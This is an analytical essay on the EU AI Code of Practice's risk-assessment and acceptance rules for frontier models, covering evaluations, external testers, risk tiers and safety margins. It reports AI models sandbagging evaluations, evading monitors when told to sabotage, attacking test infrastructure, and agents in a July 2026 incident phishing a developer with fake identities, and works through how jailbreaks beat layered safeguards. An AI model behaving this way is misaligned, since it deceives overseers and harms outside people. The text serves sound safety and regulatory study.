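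Risk modelling connects evaluation results to actual harm. The company builds on its scenarios to set out the steps by which the model could lead to that harm. For a model's answers to difficult virology questions to lead to an epidemic, for example, someone must want to cause one, get the answers past the safeguards, obtain the materials, do the laboratory work and release the pathogen. Evaluations mostly inform one or two of these steps, and the company has to use other evidence for the rest.

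Finally, Measure 3.4 requires an estimate of both the probability and the severity of the harm. The Code is relaxed about the form of the estimate:

| Form | Example | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Qualitative score | "moderate" or "critical" | Rank risks within one company |
| Qualitative matrix | "probability: unlikely", "impact: high" | See whether likelihood or damage drives the rating |
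| Quantitative matrix | 1–5% probability, €1–10 billion damage | Calculate an expected loss and compare it with another estimate |
| Probability distribution | A curve over possible amounts of damage | Read off the chance of a very large loss |

With the figures in the third row, the expected loss is between €10 million (1% of €1 billion) and €500 million (5% of €10 billion). The range is wide, but a regulator can ask where it came from and whether new evidence has narrowed it. A rating of "moderate" satisfies the Code equally well, provided that the company reached it using methods that are at least state of the art.

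Companies must continue the analysis after release by monitoring how their models behave in use, including inside their own products. They must consider methods such as user feedback, bug bounties, privacy-preserving analysis of logs, and searches of online forums and known malware. At the July 2026 meeting with signatories, according to CADE, the AI Office presented ways that data on actual use can complement tests before release. A company may have to revise its Model Report because of what it finds.

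### What makes an evaluation good enough

Appendix 3 sets the standard for evaluations in the full assessment. The quick tests at trigger points don't have to meet it.

An evaluation needs internal validity, meaning that its result is accurate in the test setting. The glossary's examples include using large enough samples, repeating runs under different conditions, and keeping test questions out of the training data. An evaluation also needs external validity, meaning that its result is a fair guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. Finally, it must be reproducible, which a company can show by letting others repeat it or by giving the AI Office the code and data.

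Testers must also use state-of-the-art elicitation, the technical work of bringing out everything a model can do. A model that can hack may still fail a hacking test because it had no access to a terminal, ran out of computing time, or refused as a result of its training. At a minimum, Appendix 3.2 requires testers to match the elicitation skills of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario, which is a very high standard if the scenario involves a state, and to give the model the tools it is likely to have in actual use.

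The testers must also minimise the risk that the model deceives them, for example by deliberately underperforming in a test (sandbagging). Even OpenAI's lowest tier for loss of control describes a model that can recognise an evaluation if prompted and may subtly underperform when instructed to.

A company that relies on safeguards to make a risk acceptable must test those safeguards as well, and the more its decision depends on a safeguard, the more thorough the test must be. If it would release a model with dangerous biological knowledge only because a filter blocks the relevant questions, it should spend a lot of effort attacking the filter. It must also estimate how likely the filter is to become less effective.

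Evaluation teams need both technical skill and knowledge of the subject. Under Appendix 3.4, signs that a tester is qualified include a doctorate, three years of relevant work, or having developed a widely used evaluation method. The company must give the team adequate staff, computing power and engineering support. Where appropriate, it must also let the team examine the model's internal workings, its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and a version with as few safeguards as possible. The team also needs enough time, which under the Code means at least 20 business days for most risks and methods.

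### Outside evaluators before release

Appendix 3.5 requires adequately qualified independent external evaluators to test the model in addition to the company's own teams. In the full assessment before release, this requirement covers each systemic risk unless one of two exceptions applies.

One exception is for a "similarly safe or safer model", which a company may treat as no riskier than a model that has already been through the process or was on the market before the Code appeared. The company makes this comparison separately for each risk, so a new model may qualify on cyber offence and still need outside testers for biological weapons risk.

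The other exception applies when the company has looked for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. The company must start the search early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and promptly notify the evaluators it identifies. If the search fails, the company has to allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The company must explain in its Model Report why it used either exception.

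Companies have to plan for the time the search takes. The company in the earlier example wants to release its model on Monday 26 July 2027. If it runs a public call for 20 business days and then gives the evaluators 20 business days to work, and there are no public holidays, it must open the call by 31 May, a week before it notifies the Commission about the model. This schedule leaves no time to choose among applicants, sign contracts or act on the evaluators' findings, so a careful company would start much earlier.

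To qualify, external evaluators need significant expertise in the risk, technical skill and experience in testing models, and suitable information security. They must also agree to protect any commercial secrets they will see. The company must give them adequate access, information, time and other resources under the same standards as its own teams, though it may run background checks. It must not store or analyse their inputs and outputs without express permission. Otherwise, it might learn their questions and train the next model to do well on them.

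The exception for failed searches is the weak point. A company could set confidentiality terms that few evaluators would accept, or demand experience that hardly anyone has, and then report that it found nobody. Having to allow for more uncertainty deters this somewhat, but the company decides how much to allow. Smaller firms have a better excuse for a failed search, and they can ask the AI Office for support.

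### Free access after release

Once a model is on the market, Measure 3.5 requires the company to give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators adequate free access to it. The company must publish suitable criteria for assessing evaluators' applications. It doesn't have to provide this access for a risk on which the model counts as similarly safe or safer.

The evaluators get the version on the market that is most capable with regard to the risk, and its chain of thought if there is one. They also get the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, such as a "helpful-only" model that hasn't been trained to refuse dangerous requests. Testing this version shows what a user could do after getting around the safeguards. Because it is also dangerous if misused, the company may give it to fewer evaluators, select them by stricter criteria and require tighter security. The company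 can provide access over the internet, on its own premises, on hardware it supplies or by publishing the model's parameters, as appropriate.

The company may use the evaluators' results only to assess and mitigate systemic risk, and it must not train its models on their tests without express permission. It also promises not to retaliate, either legally, for instance with a lawsuit, or technically, for instance by closing their accounts. This protection covers both the testing and the publication of findings, as long as the evaluators:

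- don't intentionally disrupt the model's availability, unless the company has expressly allowed it;
- don't intentionally access or use confidential user data in violation of EU law and, if they come across such data, collect only what they need, keep it private and delete it as soon as the law allows;
- don't deliberately use their access in ways that seriously endanger the public;
- don't use their findings to threaten anyone, although disclosure under a policy agreed in advance doesn't count as a threat;
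- follow the company's public procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

That procedure can't let the company delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings. If an evaluator reports a way around the safeguards on Monday 2 August 2027, the company can normally hold back publication until 13 September, leaving public holidays aside. The company may delay longer only where exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would materially increase the systemic risk. A jailbreak still unfixed after six weeks might well meet that test, so the limit would be weakest for the most serious findings.

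The Code does not make entirely clear whether the promise against retaliation also protects evaluators who test a model before release. The promise appears in the Measure on monitoring after release, but it refers to "the independent external evaluators" without limiting the term. Pre-release evaluators would be wise to write the same protection into their contracts.

### Who counts as independent

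Samwald and colleagues define an independent evaluator as a person or organisation with no financial, operational or management dependence on the company, its subsidiaries or its associates. The evaluator must also reach its conclusions free from the company's control, supported by contractual safeguards and conflict-of-interest policies.

The word "financial" makes the definition hard to apply, because evaluators who work before release often need payment and the company is the obvious payer. A single fee probably doesn't make a large organisation with many clients dependent, but it may do so for a small one that earns most of its income from one AI developer. The definition doesn't specify how much payment counts as dependence.

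The AI Office has begun to develop requirements for the external evaluators whom companies engage under the Code. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), published on 12 June, invited experts to contribute. The AI Office selected 20 organisations, and experts from 19 attended an online workshop on 15 July. At the workshop, the AI Office presented a proposal for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Participants were broadly positive but asked for clarifications and suggested ways to score financial and management independence. The AI Office published its response on 21 October 2026 and described it as its current view, which may change as the field develops.

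If the AI Office published a system for scoring evaluators, a company that rejected several high-scoring candidates would also find it harder to claim that nobody was qualified.

The workshop did not cover the experts whom the Commission may appoint to evaluate a model under Article 92(3) of the Act. The independence criteria for experts in the Commission's draft enforcement rules cover shared ownership, management, staff and resources, and contracts over the preceding 12 months. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found these criteria relevant but too narrow and weak. The Code's definition has no 12-month limit. The rules for outsiders picked by a company may therefore end up stricter, at least on paper, than those for outsiders picked by the regulator.

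### Why precise probabilities are out of reach

Even excellent evaluators can't provide what Measure 3.4 seems to invite, a well-founded number for the probability of a catastrophe.

One difficulty is that ruling out rare failures takes many tests. If testers try 100 attacks on a model's safeguards and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 failed attacks in a row. Even that assumes their attacks are a fair sample of those people will try in the real world, where someone who finds a method that works will use it repeatedly and share it.

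The pathway to harm adds much more uncertainty. Suppose that a biological attack requires five steps, and that the company knows the probability of each step only to within a factor of three in either direction. If the errors are independent, the combined estimate is uncertain by a factor of about 12 in either direction, so a central estimate of 1% could mean anything from about 0.09% to 12%. If all the errors are in the same direction, the factor is 243. Some steps are more uncertain than a factor of three, such as the number of people who would attempt an attack if it became easier. For loss of control, there is no historical record of catastrophes from which to calculate a rate.

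The tests are also immature. The Joint Research Centre concluded that safety benchmarks for the Code's risk categories are still in development and that capability tests alone are not enough. It proposed combining capability triggers with safety benchmarks, so that a model could attract attention for its behaviour as well as its capabilities. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) gathers evidence about models under the Code in a dashboard meant to help people inspect it. The dashboard does not certify any model as safe or compliant.

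OpenAI treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools and techniques may later reveal more. Some of its evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a dangerous threshold, but a high score does not show that it has. OpenAI therefore makes a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. It says it estimates the probability and severity of harm for CBRN, cyber offence and loss of control, but its public framework does not include the probabilities. Its method for harmful manipulation is still at an early stage, although the Code requires an estimate for that risk as well. OpenAI also says that nuclear weapons risks cannot be fully studied outside a classified setting.

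According to the European Commission's summary of the paper on proportionality, tests that give more insight into a risk may also take more time, data, computing power or access to sensitive systems. A company will usually learn more from an uplift study with laboratory work than from a question set, but the study may take months, and the model could change in the meantime. The Code's minimum of "state of the art" doesn't settle how much effort a company must put into reducing its uncertainty.

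The drafters were probably right to accept estimates in words, since requiring percentages would have produced many figures more precise than the evidence supported. But estimates in words make it harder to judge how accurate similar assessments have been in the past, which companies should take into account under Measure 4.1. If a company estimates a 5–10% chance of a serious cyber incident within a year for each of several models, it can later compare that range with what happened. If it wrote "unlikely" each time, it will have much less to check.

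## Setting risk tiers and acceptance criteria

A risk estimate leads to a decision only if the company has a rule for how much risk it will accept. Under Commitment 4, each signatory writes this rule itself, justifies it in its Framework and applies it to every model. Measure 4.1 sets conditions for the rule but gives no figure for the maximum acceptable risk.

### What Measure 4.1 requires

The company has to define systemic risk tiers for each risk it has identified. Each tier must describe what a model can do, such as solving half of a given set of hacking tasks. The definition may also include the model's propensities, risk estimates or other suitable metrics, but an estimate such as "a 1% chance of causing €1 billion in damage" isn't enough on its own. The Code probably requires capabilities because a company can test them before anyone gets hurt, whereas an estimate of damage also depends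 on guesses about attackers.

Tiers must also be measurable, but the chapter's glossary does not define the word. A test score clearly qualifies, but companies often use looser wording. For example, the highest cyber tier in OpenAI's public framework includes a model that can build working attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems". Two experts could agree on the test results and still disagree about whether they amount to "many". OpenAI addresses this with proxy tests, deciding in advance which scores suggest that a model may have reached a tier, but its public framework does not include those scores.

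At least one tier must lie beyond what the model has reached, so that the company can forecast when a model will reach it and prepare safeguards. Without such a tier, the company would have no rule for higher levels of risk.

A model that reaches a risk tier may still be safe enough to release. For example, a company might accept a model in its second cyber tier if it has identity checks and filters, but reject any model in its third tier, whatever the safeguards. Measure 4.1 therefore requires companies to describe how they will use their tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable.

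For some risks, a company may use other criteria instead of tiers. Suppose it has identified child sexual abuse material as a systemic risk of an image-producing model. Grading the model's ability to make such images would be pointless, so the company would do better to set a maximum failure rate for its safeguards in tests. Measure 4.1 allows this only if tiers are unsuitable and the risk is not one of the four specified systemic risks, which always require tiers.

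The company must then justify how its criteria ensure that each risk is acceptable. This justification can become circular, because the glossary defines acceptance criteria as the criteria by which a company decides whether risks are acceptable, and the Code does not define "acceptable" separately. A company could argue that a risk is acceptable because it meets the criteria, and that the criteria are right because only acceptable risks meet them. To avoid this circularity, the company needs a standard from outside its own Framework, such as a comparison with the risks that the public already tolerates from other technologies.

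A company must also justify the overall risk from the model. If it accepts a 1% chance of catastrophe per year for each of the four specified risks, and they are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe per year is 3.9%. The risks are probably not independent, since a model that is good at hacking is also better at escaping its developer's control. The Code does not specify how to combine them. OpenAI's public framework describes a review of the tiers for each category of risk but no method for combining the categories. A company that rates risks with words such as "moderate" will find it particularly hard to explain their combined level.

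### Why companies set the level themselves

One obstacle to writing thresholds into the Code was that Article 55 sets no level of acceptable risk, and a code cannot add to the duties in the Act. The chapter's introduction on artificialintelligenceact.eu, apparently written by the drafters, mentions "challenging legal constraints", which may include this one.

One practical reason is that tests go out of date quickly. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), its new model GPT-6 Astra scored 100% in September 2026 on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that some of the answers had been in the training data, so it built a new test from 20 vulnerabilities disclosed more recently. If the drafters had tied a threshold to the best tests of July 2025, it might already be useless.

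A single threshold would also fit some companies badly. The Code's recitals make scrutiny proportionate to the risk, which depends on more than the model's abilities. A company that offers its model only to vetted customers can monitor its use and withdraw it later, so it may reasonably accept a higher level of capability than a company that lets anyone download its model and can do neither.

The obvious objection is that the company sets the acceptance criteria, tests the model and judges the results, often with a great deal of revenue depending on the outcome. Martino Lena adds that providers have discretion over what counts as an adequate justification. The recitals give her some support by recognising the precautionary principle, especially where scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment. A lack of good tests should therefore count in favour of stricter tiers.

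Competition makes self-grading worse, because a company that sets a strict tier bears the disadvantage alone. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed industry-wide capability limits, citing the competitive disadvantage of having paused work on their most capable models in September, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). They want developers to show sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems.

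OpenAI would measure capability mainly by perplexity, together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and lower is better. A model that gives the correct piece a probability of one in eight, as a geometric average, has a perplexity of 8. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step. OpenAI's published values also come from its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. A perplexity limit could not replace the tiers in Measure 4.1, because it measures general ability and not the ability to do a specific kind of harm. It might still work as a trigger point for quick tests.

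Letting companies set the level was a defensible choice in 2025, and it still is for risks that nobody knows how to measure. It is harder to defend for biological weapons and hacking, where several developers have set similar thresholds. For those risks, the AI Office could publish a minimum tier without going far beyond what the science supports.

### What the safety margin has to cover

When a company applies its criteria, it must include a safety margin appropriate to the risk. The margin must account for limitations, changes and uncertainties in three areas.

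The sources of the risk can change after the assessment, for example if users connect the model to better tools or the company gives it more computing time for each answer. The margin should probably be wide enough to cover such changes at least until the next full assessment. For a company's most capable models, that is normally no more than six months later, because the company must then give the AI Office an updated Model Report.

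The assessment itself can be wrong. The Code lists poor elicitation and the historical accuracy of similar assessments as examples of what to consider. If a company's last three models all turned out to be about 30% better at hacking than its tests had shown, a 10% safety margin for the fourth would be hard to justify.

Safeguards can also fail because people get around them or because a model disables or undermines them. In OpenAI's tests with cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol. But an average refusal rate is a poor guide to what a persistent attacker can do. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the refusals, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting past them at least once. This isn't the chance of a successful attack, because OpenAI has other layers of protection behind the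 refusals.

Safety margins can be qualitative. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. In early August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the highest level in its voluntary policy, and it tightened its controls before it had a firm result. Martino Lena notes that OpenAI also counted refusals as successes when it tested what Astra could do. A model that declines a hacking task may well be able to do it, so this scoring avoids underrating the model but may overrate it. She describes the scoring as a choice about which error to prefer, and says the system card (the safety document OpenAI published with the model) doesn't distinguish that choice from a technical decision.

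### A constructed example

In this invented example, a company sets a cyber tier at 50% success on a suite of hacking tasks. Its new model solves 30 of 88 tasks, or 34%. With so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the model's true success rate is wide, from about 24% to 44%. The company also expects better tools and prompts to raise the model's scores by a factor of 1.2 in the months after release.

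| Figure the company starts from | Before elicitation | After elicitation (× 1.2) | Has the model reached the tier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured score | 34% | 41% | No |
| Upper end of an 80% confidence interval | 41% | 49% | No |
| Upper end of a 95% confidence interval | 44% | 53% | Yes |

All three calculations include a margin, so a company could claim to have followed Measure 4.1 with any of them.

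The 41% figure looks too weak. It allows for better elicitation, but not for the uncertainty that comes from measuring the model's ability on 88 tasks. The margin must account for uncertainties in the assessment, so a company that used this figure would have to explain why it ignored an uncertainty it could easily calculate.

The 53% figure is the better reading of "appropriate" for a risk as serious as cyber offence. If the factor of 1.2 is right, there is roughly a 7% chance that the model's true success rate after elicitation is above 50%. That chance is high if reaching the tier means that criminals could shut down hospitals, but probably acceptable if it only means that the company should monitor users more closely.

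Always using the upper end would lead the company to treat many harmless models as dangerous, and the extra safeguards would hinder people who use the model to find and fix vulnerabilities. The company can often solve this problem by testing more. If the model had solved 51 of 150 tasks, which is also 34%, the upper end of the 95% interval after elicitation would be just under 50%. Unlike a rule based on the measured score, a rule based on the upper end therefore gives companies a reason to run larger tests.

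The row for the 80% interval is the most worrying, because a company could choose that interval after seeing that the 95% interval gave a result it didn't want. The Code doesn't specify a confidence level. The company should write its level into the Framework before testing, and the AI Office should be suspicious if the level changes between models.

The factor of 1.2 is also an estimate. With a factor of 1.5, even the measured score would reach 51%. If the company thinks the factor could be anywhere between 1.0 and 1.4, and that this error is independent of the error from the small number of tasks, the upper end rises from 53% to about 55%.

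A careful company would also ask whether 50% is the right threshold for the tier, because an attacker can usually try again. If the model had an independent 34% chance of solving each task on every attempt, it would succeed within three attempts 71% of the time. The real figure would be lower, since some tasks are beyond the model, but still higher than 34%.

### GPT-6 Astra and the missing tier

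OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's voluntary policy, has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- it can find unknown flaws and build working attacks on them, at all levels of severity, in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention;
- it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

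OpenAI considered the evidence on Astra preliminary when it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) on 18 August, but by 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the threshold. The model had broken out of a browser's sandbox (the barrier that separates web pages from the rest of the computer) and run commands on the machine. It had also combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to gain full control from an ordinary user account.

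OpenAI took the cautious view, but its wording would also have allowed a company that wanted to avoid the designation to argue that one browser and one operating system are not "many" critical systems.

OpenAI (2026) published its framework for the EU on 28 May, just over three months earlier. The highest of its three cyber tiers, Tier 3, is worded almost identically to the Critical threshold. Based on OpenAI's own finding, Astra therefore appears to have reached the top tier of the public framework, although Measure 4.1 requires a tier that the model has not reached.

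OpenAI responded in several ways, but none clearly fills the gap. It justified Astra's release on 3 September by saying it believed the model's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which mostly dates from 2023, because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds. By November it had introduced safety cases and a safety review before a model moves to the next stage of development or deployment, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A safety case can help show that a risk is acceptable, but it doesn't replace a tier for a specified risk.

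OpenAI may have added a fourth tier to its confidential Framework. In its public framework, OpenAI promises to publish changes within 30 days of a material update, and a new tier would surely be one. If OpenAI added the tier before releasing Astra, the public should have learned about it by 3 October 2026. OpenAI could also argue that Astra with its safeguards is below Tier 3, because the framework states that its tiers incorporate risk estimates. This argument is weak because the description of Tier 3 refers only to what a model can do.

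If OpenAI had no fourth tier, it fell short of Measure 4.1 on this point, however good Astra's safeguards were. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and Astra reached Critical, the top level, about seven months later. A company that reviewed its tiers only once a year could miss a whole level. After the 2025 revision, OpenAI had also not yet specified its responses to Critical thresholds, which *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticised. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections.

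A higher cyber tier could be based on cost. METR's suggested tier already uses cost, covering only attacks that are no more expensive than hiring human experts. The Code's glossary describes a typical non-state attacker as about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million for one operation. A fourth tier might cover a model that can carry out such an operation for €10,000, since an attacker with €1 million could then run a hundred of them. The cost would be measurable, at least in a simulated network.

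A company could also define a tier that no model will reach for decades, such as the ability to disable the power grids of several countries on the same day. This would satisfy the requirement for an unreached tier without constraining the company in the meantime. To prevent this, the AI Office would have to insist that tiers be "appropriate" and ask why the company has no tier between its current models' capabilities and the extreme one.

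### Known and novel weapons

For chemical and biological weapons, the main distinction is between known and novel threats. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers models that significantly help with known weapons, and CB-2 covers those that significantly help with novel ones. OpenAI's CBRN tiers are similar. Tier 2 covers models that enable novices with a basic technical background to create known biological or chemical threats. Tier 3 covers models that enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, comparable to a new agent in the most dangerous class on the US government's list.

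According to METR, companies including Anthropic (for Claude Opus 4), OpenAI (for ChatGPT Agent) and Google DeepMind (for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think) already treat the lower level as reached or possibly reached. They therefore need a higher tier, which for Anthropic would be CB-2 if its Framework for the EU uses the same thresholds.

Those models also make the lower tier easier to measure, because a developer can compare a new model's benchmark results with theirs. No such reference model exists for novel weapons. A study could test whether novices can make a harmless stand-in for a known agent, but nobody can safely check whether a model's design for a new pathogen would work. Companies therefore have to rely on indirect signs, such as the model's skill at designing harmless proteins, and such skills are just as useful for medicine.

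OpenAI measures how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021. If it used today's tools as the baseline, the measured help would shrink every time a competitor released a strong model, and OpenAI's own model could drop out of its risk tier without having changed.

OpenAI's Tier 3 also includes a model that can complete the whole process of making a dangerous biological agent without human help, whether or not the agent is new. A threshold based only on novelty would miss this model, even though the model could let people with no laboratory skills make a known pathogen. But a company that puts both dangers in one tier can't tell from the tier alone which safeguards it needs.

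Neither the template nor the policy covers much of the rest of CBRN. METR excludes radiological weapons from its tier because it expects them to cause relatively few deaths, and nuclear weapons because the materials are so hard to obtain. Both reasons are fair, but a company that relies on them must still justify in its Framework why these risks are acceptable.

### Loss of control

The 2025 version of OpenAI's policy listed sandbagging, autonomous replication and undermining safeguards as "research categories". OpenAI said they did not yet meet its criteria for tracking. According to The Decoder, one criterion is that the danger can be measured. All three areas fall under loss of control, a risk for which the Code requires measurable tiers. OpenAI's framework for the EU now has three tiers for this risk, but it describes them as exploratory except where they concern AI self-improvement.

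Loss of control is difficult to test for because part of the dangerous ability is the ability to defeat the test. A model is in OpenAI's Tier 2 for loss of control if it works at the level of a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods. In Tier 3, monitoring can no longer reliably detect or rule out that the model is evading human control. A good result on the company's tests is therefore weak evidence that a model belongs in a lower tier, because a model in the highest tier could produce the same result.

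The boundary is hard to apply to Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the model could underperform in evaluations undetected when OpenAI told it to, and could sometimes evade internal monitors when asked to carry out sabotage. It is unclear whether this counts as "reliably", because the framework doesn't state how often a model must succeed or against which monitors. OpenAI adds that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than its predecessor, and that most of the worrying results came from tests in which it was told to evade monitoring.

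Whether people lose control of a model depends on what it tends to do as well as what it can do. OpenAI tested this after an incident in July 2026, when agents running a hacking evaluation broke into another company's systems. It gave models very hard tasks and a tempting chance to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the infrastructure in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

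Measure 4.1 allows a company to add propensities to a tier, and the text seems to permit a tier that a model reaches only if it is both able and inclined to escape control. A company could then keep a very capable model below the tier because it behaved well in tests. That would be unwise, because a model that recognised the tests could behave differently outside them. It seems safer to base the tier on capabilities and use evidence about propensities when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

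For its AI research tier, METR avoids the problem by measuring a more ordinary ability, completing eight-hour machine-learning projects. For sabotage, it suggests only that a model would need to be highly reliable on long projects. A company could also measure how reliable its monitoring is by instructing the model to sabotage a task and counting how often its monitors notice. The tier would begin where they catch fewer than, say, 95% of attempts. OpenAI seems to be moving in this direction, as its proposal of 30 November would make reliable monitoring the focus of the first industry-wide threshold.

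### Harmful manipulation

Under the 2023 version of OpenAI's policy, a model reached the Critical level for persuasion if its content could "convince almost anyone to take action on a belief" against their interests. OpenAI dropped the category in 2025, arguing that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, and moved it to its rules on model behaviour, its limits on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi quotes the 2023 definition and calls OpenAI's argument unpersuasive.

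The old threshold, that a model could convince "almost anyone", would not have been much use under the Code because nobody can test for it. It was also too high, since a model could do enormous damage in a close election by persuading one voter in fifty.

A workable tier might compare the model with people in a controlled study. The model would reach the tier if conversations with it shifted opinions by five percentage points more than conversations with a trained campaigner. But even the study described earlier, with 9,800 people per group, would measure the shift only to within about 1.4 points. If the company measured four points, the upper end of the interval would be 5.4, which would put the model in the tier. The result would also apply only to the topic and country of the study.

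Much of the danger also depends on factors outside the model. A four-point shift that changes little among a thousand people can decide an election among ten million. Tiers may include other metrics, such as the expected number of users, but the company must still define the tiers in terms of capabilities.

OpenAI's public framework has no tier for this risk. Even if the company is right to prefer monitoring after release, it doesn't comply with Measure 4.1 unless its confidential Framework includes one. A rough tier based on one controlled study, with its weaknesses stated, would at least give the AI Office something to question.

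## Deciding whether to proceed and what protections to apply

Under Measure 4.2, a company must determine that a model's systemic risks are acceptable before it proceeds with developing the model, making it available on the market or using it. The chapter's glossary includes use "by the Signatory or other actors", so the requirement also covers a model that never leaves the company.

If the risks are unacceptable, or the company can foresee that they soon will be, it must add protections and then repeat the assessment before it proceeds. Where necessary, it must also keep the model off the market, restrict access through licences or usage rules, or withdraw or recall the model.

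The company in the earlier example plans to release its model on Monday 26 July 2027. Suppose that on Friday 9 July it finds the cyber risk unacceptable because its testers can get past the model's refusals within an hour. It adds a filter and identity checks, and gives the testers 20 business days to attack the new version. They start on 12 July and finish on 6 August, so the release is delayed by at least two weeks. The company can reuse its analysis of biological weapons if that is still valid, but it should check that the fix hasn't made something else worse. Samwald and colleagues note, for example, that training on samples of bad behaviour can make the same behaviour harder to spot later.

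The Code is less clear about what a company must do if it finds the weakness after release. Taken literally, Measure 4.2 doesn't let the company keep selling the model while repairing it, because continued sale also makes the model available. But the company has to withdraw or restrict the model only "as necessary", so a milder step than switching it off may be enough. For example, the company could limit the model to vetted customers for a few weeks, provided the remaining risk is acceptable during that time.

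None of these steps works once the company has published the model's parameters for download, because it can't retrieve the copies. The safety margin for such a model therefore has to cover whatever people may do with it years later, including removing its safeguards.

### Does the Code require companies to pause training?

Measure 4.2 treats development in the same way as release. The sensible reading is that when a model's risks become unacceptable, the company must stop work that adds to them, above all training that makes the model more capable. "Development" can't mean everything a company does to an unfinished model, because making a model safer often means training it further, and reassessing it means running it. A company that had to stop both might never make the risk acceptable again.

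Several parts of the chapter support a duty to pause in this sense. Its risk management rules also cover models still in development, and quick tests tied to training compute give results during a training run. If those results are worrying enough, a full assessment follows, and Measure 4.2 applies if the outcome is unfavourable.

On the other hand, the Code never requires a full assessment at a fixed point during training, only the less rigorous quick tests. Measure 4.2's steps for dealing with an unacceptable risk include several restrictions on sale but no halt to training. The Act also exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, and a code of practice can't override that exemption.

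Whether a company can continue training a model depends largely on how the model could cause harm before release. Criminals can't use an unreleased model to help with a cyberattack unless they steal it or have someone inside the company. Better security removes most of that risk, and the company can then continue training. If the security would take a year to build, the company has to pause or train a weaker model in the meantime.

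Loss of control is different because a model can do damage while its developer is training or testing it. Wright (2026), in *AI Round-Up*, describes an incident at the AI Security Institute, the UK government body that tests advanced models. During hacking evaluations in July 2026, AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities and sent phishing emails to persuade a developer on a real open-source project to approve malicious code. The institute noticed the traffic leaving its network and contained the incident within about an hour. The Code doesn't bind the institute, but a company that saw this behaviour in its own unfinished model and couldn't contain it would struggle to justify training a stronger version.

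The Code requires a company to pause training only where continuing would itself create an unacceptable risk that the company can't otherwise reduce. If a company's Framework sets acceptance criteria only for release, the company has no rule to apply during a training run, even though Commitment 4 also requires it to decide whether to proceed with development. It would do better to set separate criteria for training, internal use and release, since a model that is too dangerous to release may still be safe enough to study on an isolated network.

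### Safeguards that withstand attack

Commitment 5 covers safety mitigations, which protect against what a model might do or help someone do. Its single Measure requires these to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", for example against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and fine-tuning that teaches the model to stop refusing.

Companies must also consider how they release and distribute the model. The Code gives eight kinds of safeguard as examples, and most of them are far weaker once an attacker has a copy of the model's parameters.

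| Safeguard | How it works | If an attacker has the parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | The model doesn't learn certain material or habits | Mostly survives, though the attacker can teach the model what is missing |
| Monitoring and filtering inputs and outputs | Separate software blocks dangerous requests and answers | The attacker runs the model without the software |
| Changing the model's behaviour | Training teaches it to refuse or to give unhelpful answers | Fine-tuning can undo it |
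| Staged access | Vetted users get the model first, and others follow if monitoring finds no problems | No longer applies |
| Tools for other actors | Outsiders get help in reducing the risks themselves | Survives if people use the tools |
| Quantitative guarantees | Calculations set limits on how the model can behave | May no longer hold once the attacker alters the model |
| Safe ecosystems for AI agents | Agents carry identification and use special protocols | The attacker can remove the identification |
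| Emerging techniques | For example, making the model's reasoning transparent, or stopping it from subverting other safeguards | Depends on the technique |

None of these is compulsory, and a company can choose others as long as the result is appropriate. But a company that publishes its model's parameters has few good options. The best is probably to remove dangerous material from the training data, which is hard to do precisely. The recitals encourage methods that reduce biological risks without unduly reducing a model's usefulness for medicine, and acknowledge that this takes more technical effort.

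A company that keeps a model's parameters private can combine several safeguards, and how it combines them matters more than the success rate of any one. Suppose that 10% of dangerous requests get past the model's refusals and 5% of the resulting answers get past a filter. If the two safeguards fail independently, only 0.5% of attempts succeed. Someone who makes 200 attempts still has a 63% chance of at least one success. If the company closes an account after 10 attempts, the chance per account falls to about 5%, but an attacker who can open 20 accounts again has a 63% chance. The company therefore also needs identity checks or a way to link accounts that belong to the same person.

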